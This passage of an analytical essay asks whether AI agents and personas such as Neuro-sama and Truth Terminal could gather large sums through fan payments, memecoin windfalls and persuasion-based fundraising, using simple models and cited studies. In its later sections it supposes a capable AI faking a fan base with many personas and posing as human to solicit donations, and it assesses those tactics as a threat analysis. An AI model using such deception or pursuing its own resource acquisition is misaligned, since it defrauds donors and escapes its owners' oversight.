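The study's claim that this income is unusually stable is weaker. It rests on the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every stream earns the same amount and close to 1 if a single stream earns everything. For income from paid messages, Neuro-sama scored 0.24 and the human VTubers 0.35 and 0.41. But the researchers deliberately chose streams with no special events, and 68% of paying fans said they paid mainly on special occasions.

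Leaving out one big event can change the result completely. If seven streams earn $1,000 each and an eighth earns $50,000, the coefficient is:

(7 × $50,000 − 7 × $1,000) ÷ (8 × $57,000) ≈ 0.75

Without the eighth stream, it would be 0. Neuro-sama's ordinary shows may well bring in steady tips, but the channel's income is very uneven when the subathon is included.

### Saying openly that it is an AI

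Neuro-sama's fans know the character is an AI. In the survey, 72% described it as a technical project by excellent developers, and nearly as many also called it a virtual friend (70%) or an electronic daughter in need of care (69%). Ye and colleagues argue that such fans judge authenticity by whether the character stays consistent, and that an AI has an advantage because it has no human performer who might slip out of the role.

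That seems right for these fans, but people who dislike AI performers had mostly stayed away or left before the survey, so its results don't show how a general audience would react to learning that a performer is an AI. To find out, researchers would have to show the same act to two randomly chosen groups and tell only one of them that the performer is an AI.

*N3on Launches 24/7 AI-Generated Stream of Himself* (Ocho, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the 22-year-old streamer N3on announced his last stream as a human being. He said an AI version of him would take over and called himself the first AI streamer in the world. X users added a correction noting that Neuro-sama had been active since 2022. Viewers called him a sellout, and he then said the stream was not AI after all.

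N3on's viewers had come for a particular man, so they lost something when an AI took his place, whereas Neuro-sama never replaced anyone. Holders of GOAT sold when they suspected that a human was typing instead of an AI. In all three cases, the audience seems to care whether it gets the kind of author it came for.

N3on also evidently thought being first was still worth claiming nearly four years after Neuro-sama's debut. Many people had still never come across an AI streamer. The Daily Dot's *An AI-powered VTuber has become the top Twitch streamer* quotes the human streamer Jynxzi, who had lost first place on Twitch to Neuro-sama's channel, as saying he had "never even heard of that".

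### Whose business it is

Neuro-sama's income arguably shows little about AI systems acquiring capital, because it belongs to an entertainment business that Vedal runs. He owns the channel and decides how to spend the money, and most paying fans say they want to support him. An agent acting alone would probably need a person or company to hold its Twitch account and receive the payments.

The objection is right about who controls the money. But the people who ran Truth Terminal also controlled its wallet, so the objection applies to the most famous windfall too. Neither case shows an AI system gathering resources for its own use.

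The objection is only partly right about who attracts the money. Vedal's silent osu! bot drew a small niche audience, while the talking character went viral almost at once, so the persona clearly matters. But humans set off the biggest surges. The character's illustrator urged viewers on during the record hype train of January 2025. A year later, while Vedal was absent, Camila, one of the VTubers from the study, started the hype train by promising to show her feet and commission a new avatar.

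Four days after Camila's train, Evil Neuro led an attempt to beat the record again, which reached only level 72. Fans had just spent heavily, so this is poor evidence of how well an AI can raise money by itself. Still, the AI-led attempt did far worse than the human-led ones, and nobody has shown that the channel could run for a year without Vedal.

### How an audience can outlast novelty

Vedal said in 2023 that part of Neuro-sama's popularity was "definitely the novelty". Its later growth is consistent with this, since a channel can remain novel to part of its audience if it keeps attracting new viewers. The survey found that 96% of fans discovered Neuro-sama through a video site's recommendations. However, most of the interviewed fans had been watching for two years or more, and fans like these were still paying, which counts against novelty as the full explanation.

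Novelty probably brought the first audience and other things kept it. The character stayed recognisable while Vedal kept changing the show, with new avatars, a sister, songs and collaborations. Fans could affect what happened next, and they had formed a community, the Swarm, with its own jokes. A memecoin persona can offer some of this, but its followers usually also hope to sell a coin, so they have a reason to leave when the price falls.

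A newcomer can't easily copy this, because Neuro-sama drew its early audience partly by being first. By late 2023 most other attempts at AI entertainment had failed to find an audience, while Neuro-sama still averaged about 5,000 viewers. Ye and colleagues (2025) chose it for their study because it had far more followers than any other AI VTuber. The hundredth AI streamer would therefore probably earn very little, in line with the sceptical argument, even though the first was still selling more subscriptions three years after its debut.

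## Whether windfalls add up across many agents

Truth Terminal's keepers raised millions of dollars in one sale, and Neuro-sama's fans have been paying for more than three years, but both characters are very unusual. Whether AI systems in general could raise a lot of capital this way depends on what happens when thousands of agents try it.

### Larger, more widespread or repeated

Windfalls could reach a large scale because one agent receives far more than Truth Terminal did, because thousands of agents each receive something, or because people pay the same agents again every year. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for the others. A record sum for a single agent requires a huge audience on just one occasion. Thousands of modest windfalls require donors who don't mind that thousands of other agents are asking too, and repeated windfalls require donors who would give again after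 seeing how the first gift turned out.

Repetition is the easiest to put into numbers. If each windfall to an agent is a fixed fraction *r* of the one before, then over its whole life the agent receives:

total = first windfall ÷ (1 − r)

An agent that starts with $1 million would receive $10 million in all if *r* is 0.9, but only $2 million if *r* is 0.5. The AI Village's second charity appeal raised 26% as much as its first, and at that rate all later appeals together would add only about 35% to the first year's total. Two appeals can't establish a rate, though, and Neuro-sama's subscriptions roughly doubled between its last two marathons. (The formula only works when *r* is below 1. Otherwise the total keeps growing for as long as the agent can keep it up.)

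### A model of shrinking windfalls

A similar calculation works for many agents. Suppose the first agent of some kind receives $1 million, and the *k*-th agent to arrive receives:

windfall = $1,000,000 ÷ k^a

The number *a* sets how quickly windfalls shrink. If *a* is 0, every agent receives $1 million. If *a* is 1, the second agent receives half as much as the first, and the tenth receives a tenth as much. These numbers are invented. For the number of agents, the table uses 17,000 because *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* reports that people had launched over 17,000 agents on Virtuals by September 2025. The table also uses 10 million to represent a world full of agents.

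| Rate of decline | 100th agent receives | 17,000th agent receives | Total for 17,000 agents | Total for 10 million agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a = 1.5 | $1,000 | $0.45 | $2.6 million | $2.6 million |
| a = 1 | $10,000 | $59 | $10.3 million | $16.7 million |
| a = 0.5 | $100,000 | $7,670 | $259 million | $6.3 billion |

With 17,000 agents, the total is a hundred times larger when *a* is 0.5 than when it is 1.5. With 10 million agents, it is more than two thousand times larger.

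When *a* is above 1, the total approaches a ceiling no matter how many agents arrive, because each new one adds so little. At *a* = 1.5, the ceiling is about $2.61 million, and the first agent alone receives 38% of it. At exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but each tenfold increase in the number of agents adds only about $2.3 million. Below 1, the total depends heavily on the number of agents. At *a* = 0.5, four times as many agents collect about twice as much money.

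Each total is proportional to the first windfall. If the first agent received $22 million, roughly the market value of the Fartcoin that Truth Terminal's keepers sold, the totals for 17,000 agents would be about $57 million, $227 million and $5.7 billion. So a large error in the first windfall changes the totals less than a moderate error in *a*.

### Why nobody knows the rate

Measuring *a* would require a list of agents in order of arrival, including those that received nothing, with the windfalls to each. No such list exists. Wallet records mix gifts with purchases and trading fees, and the crypto market moved so much between 2024 and 2026 that early and late agents aren't directly comparable.

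Researchers would also have to decide which agents to count. Truth Terminal's wallet held $656,000 on paper five days after GOAT appeared, and Lobstar Wilde received about $290,000 in its first few days. For 17,000 agents, the model gives a total of about $5 million if Lobstar Wilde was the second agent of its kind (*a* is about 1.2) and about $6 billion if it was the thousandth (*a* is about 0.12).

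The second estimate is far too high because it treats a rare winner as typical of agents that arrived around the same time, when nearly all of the others received little or nothing. The first estimate isn't trustworthy either, because it ignores those others.

The total doesn't depend on the order in which we add up the windfalls. To estimate how much money agents could gather, we can therefore sort the windfalls by size and look at how far the money spreads beyond the biggest winners. This wouldn't show whether novelty was the reason, because sorted sizes would also decline in a pure lottery. There is some evidence on how the money spreads, but most of it concerns token values, not gifts.

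### Three million coins and a few winners

Launching a coin on pump.fun costs only a few dollars, according to *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens* (2026). *The Memecoin Phenomenon* (2025) reports that people had made more than 3 million coins there by November 2024, or about seven a minute.

Registering an agent is similarly easy. ERC-8004 is a standard that gives an AI agent a public identity on a blockchain, so that strangers can look it up and rate it. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, counted more than 170,000 registrations on three blockchains between late January and 13 May 2026. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had both a valid description file and at least one working address where they could be reached. That comes to about 12,000 agents. Many of the rest were placeholders registered in bulk. On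 Ethereum, 446 transactions created nearly half of the agents.

Agent counts that include placeholders can overstate both crowding and opportunity, because placeholders don't compete for attention and nobody will send them money.

A few agent tokens hold most of the market's value. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, since updated with prices from 1 September 2026) examined 979 tokens from projects that combine AI agents with blockchains. The ten largest held 57.8% of the total value, and the top tenth held 91.1%. With the tokens ranked by size, the model reproduces the top ten's share when *a* is about 1.2, but the values of the smaller tokens fall even faster than that. In such a market, thousands more small tokens would add almost nothing to the total.

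This is a better guide to crypto projects in general than to personas. About three quarters of the value belongs to infrastructure such as blockchains and computing networks, and Shen and colleagues left out the 216 tokens that were listed only as AI memecoins. Those tokens were together worth $497 million, less than half of GOAT's value at its peak.

Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, found even more concentration in a much smaller sample. Among 13 agent projects with listed tokens, Virtuals had about 90% of the total market capitalisation, at $409 million, leaving roughly $45 million for the other 12. However, Virtuals is a platform, not a persona, and adding one large project to a sample of 13 can greatly change the result.

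The treasuries in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* are a closer measure of what agents received. The ten agents' treasuries held about $27 million in total at their peaks, and ai16z had 84% of that. The sample was limited to agents whose treasuries and trades were publicly visible, so the exact share isn't meaningful, but it fits the same pattern.

### One pool of attention or many

The economist Herbert Simon argued in 1971 that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so attention becomes scarce when information is plentiful. AI personas are a clear case because a language model can write posts all day at very little cost, while each reader has no more time to read them.

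Suppose people who enjoy AI personas have $10 million a year to spend on them. If that amount is fixed, the total is the same whether one agent receives all of it or 10,000 agents receive an average of $1,000 each, and a new agent's windfall reduces what other agents receive. If each agent instead brings in people who weren't paying before, the total grows and the windfalls add up.

If the pool is fixed at $10 million, launching an agent costs $5, and everyone has the same chance of winning, people will keep launching agents until there are 2 million of them. They will then have spent $10 million to win $10 million, so the owners as a group will have gained nothing. In reality, the best-placed owners would keep some profit and many others would lose money, but the sum of all windfalls would still overstate the owners' combined net gain.

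Shen and colleagues' figures fit a fixed or shrinking pool better than a growing one. Between March 2025 and August 2026, the number of listed tokens among the projects they classified rose from 387 to 854, while their combined value fell from $23.1 billion to $15.2 billion. The average value per token fell by 70%. However, crowding can't explain the fall in combined value, just as it couldn't in the 2025 crash. The crypto market was weak for much of this period, so the pool could grow again in a better market.

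It could also grow because most people have never followed an AI persona. Truth Terminal had 113,000 followers when GOAT took off, a tiny fraction of the audience on X. Simon's limit applies to all human attention, and AI personas could take much more of it from television or human influencers before reaching that limit. Neuro-sama has grown in roughly this way. But people who like watching an AI streamer won't necessarily send it large sums of money.

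Agents might eventually become a paying audience for one another, but so far they spend very little. Shen and colleagues found 432,913 payments through the x402 payment system on the Base blockchain up to September 2026, worth $130,171 in total. The median payment was about a tenth of a cent, and the number of payments per month fell from 240,098 in March to 1,098 in August. They caution that the figures leave out other payment systems and blockchains, so the true total is higher, but it would have to be thousands of times higher to matter here.

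In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen proposed a reason why a few performers take most of the money in markets like these. A singer can record a song once and sell it to millions, and listeners don't regard several mediocre singers as a substitute for one excellent singer. Slightly better performers can therefore earn far more. Both conditions hold for AI personas. A post takes the same work to write for a hundred readers as for a million.

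Talent like that of Rosen's singers is normally hard to copy, but Xia and colleagues point out that an AI agent's capabilities can be duplicated at close to zero cost. If a witty persona can have a thousand equally witty copies by next week, wit can't be what makes it a star. Being the persona people already know is still scarce, so copying probably makes the money even more concentrated.

If a few agents receive most of the money, the number of agents is a poor guide to the total. An estimate of how much the top agent could receive is more useful.

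### What the most famous man drew

Donald Trump's memecoin is rough evidence on whether windfalls add up across many agents. He promoted it to his followers three days before his second inauguration in January 2025, when memecoin prices were still near their peak. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Close to a million investors of the Trump memecoin lost a collective*, reports that Trump's financial disclosures show $636 million in earnings from the coin.

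The article also cites the blockchain analysts at Nansen, who found that of 1.48 million wallets that had bought the coin, 988,905 had lost a combined $3.81 billion by the end of June 2026. Fewer than 500,000 wallets had gained. Their gains totaled about $4 billion and went mostly to people who bought in the first few hours. Even here, the disclosed earnings of Trump, the coin's creator, equal only about a sixth of buyers' losses. By July the price had fallen 97% from its high.

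He was selling something of his own, so his earnings aren't strictly a windfall. Companies affiliated with his business own roughly 80% of the coins, and he earns fees on each trade. To match him, an AI persona would have to sell something of its own rather than wait for gifts. It would also need about 29 times the market value of Truth Terminal's Fartcoin sale.

Fame might raise more than the $636 million in a hotter market or with a better-designed coin, but it is hard to think of a persona, human or artificial, with a better starting position than Trump. Many of his buyers also hoped that the price would surge during his presidency, a reason to buy that an AI persona can't offer.

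These sums are small compared with what the leading AI companies earn from useful products, which is now tens of billions of dollars a year. A company with annual revenue of $40 billion would take in $636 million in about six days and $22 million in about five hours. Revenue overstates what these companies gain, because their costs are enormous, but their customers keep paying each month. An AI system that could do valuable work would probably raise more by selling that work than by collecting windfalls.

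### Inventing firsts, multiplying personas and hiding the AI

The model assumes that later agents do roughly what the first one did. A more capable AI might instead find new things to be the first to do. If it found ten a year, each worth $1 million and followed by imitators with *a* at 1.5, the ten and their imitators would together bring in about $26 million a year.

This objection is serious, since Ai-Da's portrait sold for over $1 million three years after Sophia's. However, people may get tired of stories about the "first AI to do something". Press coverage is also limited, and an unreported first is worth very little. Rival AI systems would be looking for firsts too, which would use up the good ones faster.

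A capable AI could also run thousands of personas and see which ones people liked. Suppose one persona in 10,000 receives $300,000, about as much as Lobstar Wilde received, and the others receive nothing. Each attempt is then worth $30 on average. That covers the few dollars it costs to launch a coin, but probably not the added cost of running a language model for weeks to build up a following. If competitors notice the profit and launch their own personas, the odds get worse for everyone.

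People already create agents in bulk. Xiong and colleagues found that the top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the registered agents on Ethereum and 54.9% on Base. They also found that the median cost of posting a fake review of an agent was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains they studied. They estimated that 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, behaved like coordinated fakes. An operator with many personas could similarly use some of them to fake a fan base for another.

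Fake fans don't bring in money themselves, so they help only if they attract real people, and each new batch of fakes makes real people trust the signs of popularity less. Anyone who exposed one persona might also expose the whole group.

An AI could instead pretend to be human. People's boredom with AI personas would then not affect it, but it would lose everyone who pays because the author is an AI. It would also have to compete with all the people who ask strangers for money online, and such requests are no longer novel. The payments could stop abruptly if donors discovered the deception, and in many places deceiving them about who is asking for their money could count as fraud.

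### Asking donors directly

Persuasion is the most important challenge to the argument, because an AI that can talk people into giving doesn't have to be famous or new. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this in nearly 19,000 conversations.

The first three experiments measured opinions about British policies before and after a text conversation. In the first, AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare. The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at a human pace and length, it did no better than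 debaters who had trained against it.

For the fourth experiment, the researchers recruited 18 professional canvassers from a British firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years, and paid them £140 an hour. Each participant had a text conversation with a canvasser, with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, or, in the control group, with an AI that discussed a neutral topic. The fundraising conversations typically lasted about ten minutes. Participants could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

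People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more than the control group on average, and those who talked to the fundraising AI gave 21.3p more. The AI persuaded more people to donate, and its donors gave more each on average. The researchers had told the AI to present concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

Novelty probably had little to do with this result. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI. Some probably guessed, if the AI answered as quickly and at as much length as in the earlier experiments, but its appeal was about the charity's work, not about being an AI. A private appeal is also still new to the thousandth donor who hears it, whereas Truth Terminal's joke is old for everyone once it has spread across X.

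The amounts are tiny, however. At 21.3p per conversation, raising £1 million would take about 4.7 million conversations, or nearly 800,000 hours of people's time. Participants were paid about £12 an hour, so each ten-minute conversation cost the researchers about £2 in pay and raised 21p for charity. Outside a paid study, an AI would first have to get strangers to stay and talk.

The £1 limit makes it hard to say what would happen with larger gifts. People may give up a small bonus much more easily than their own savings, or a persuasive AI might get hundreds of pounds from a few of them. The study also didn't test whether people would give to the AI itself. Save the Children is a well-known charity, and many of the same donors would presumably refuse to send money to a chatbot's wallet.

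The effect also didn't last. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice, without a new conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what people gave. An AI fundraiser would therefore probably have to persuade its donors again each time, and nobody has tested whether a second conversation works as well as the first.

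This result shows that novelty alone is not a sufficient argument against large windfalls. If AI systems could reach millions of people cheaply and privately, the decline in payments to public personas would be weak evidence of how much those systems could raise.

### Competitors, platforms, courts and owners

A capable AI would still face several obstacles, the most general of which is competition. Once one charity or persona uses a persuasive AI, others can use the same model. A donor who might give generously when one eloquent agent writes each year will probably stop answering when ten write each day. In this respect persuasion is like novelty, because it works best for whoever uses it early.

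Platform owners decide who can reach an audience. Twitch once banned Neuro-sama for two weeks, and the AI Village's second fundraiser had to run with almost no outreach to humans. Hackenburg and colleagues expect platforms to tighten their identity checks as AI becomes more powerful, which would hurt an operator with thousands of personas much more than one with a single well-known character. The researchers are less sure that people will learn to dismiss arguments from AI, because earlier research didn't find that labelling messages as AI-generated made them less persuasive.

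Legal risk, by contrast, limits the big winners, which would otherwise receive most of the money, but barely affects the small ones, because lawyers prefer large targets. The ElizaOS team handed over its remaining treasury to settle a claim from token holders, but nobody is likely to sue an agent that received $150.

Buyers have also had many chances to learn. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025) warns that manipulators may fake trading in memecoins to lure buyers. Nearly a million wallets lost money on Trump's coin alone. Some of their owners will never buy another memecoin, and others will sell much sooner next time. But experience doesn't protect everyone. Traders still bid MOLT up to around $100 million in January 2026, a year after agent tokens had crashed.

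Even a large total might not give any AI system much capital. If 17,000 agents received $259 million between them, the money would sit in thousands of wallets that mostly belong to different people, who would spend it in different ways. It could be used as one fund only if the agents controlled their own keys and agreed on a purpose, or if one owner controlled a large share of the agents. Even Truth Terminal's assets are held by a foundation that humans run.
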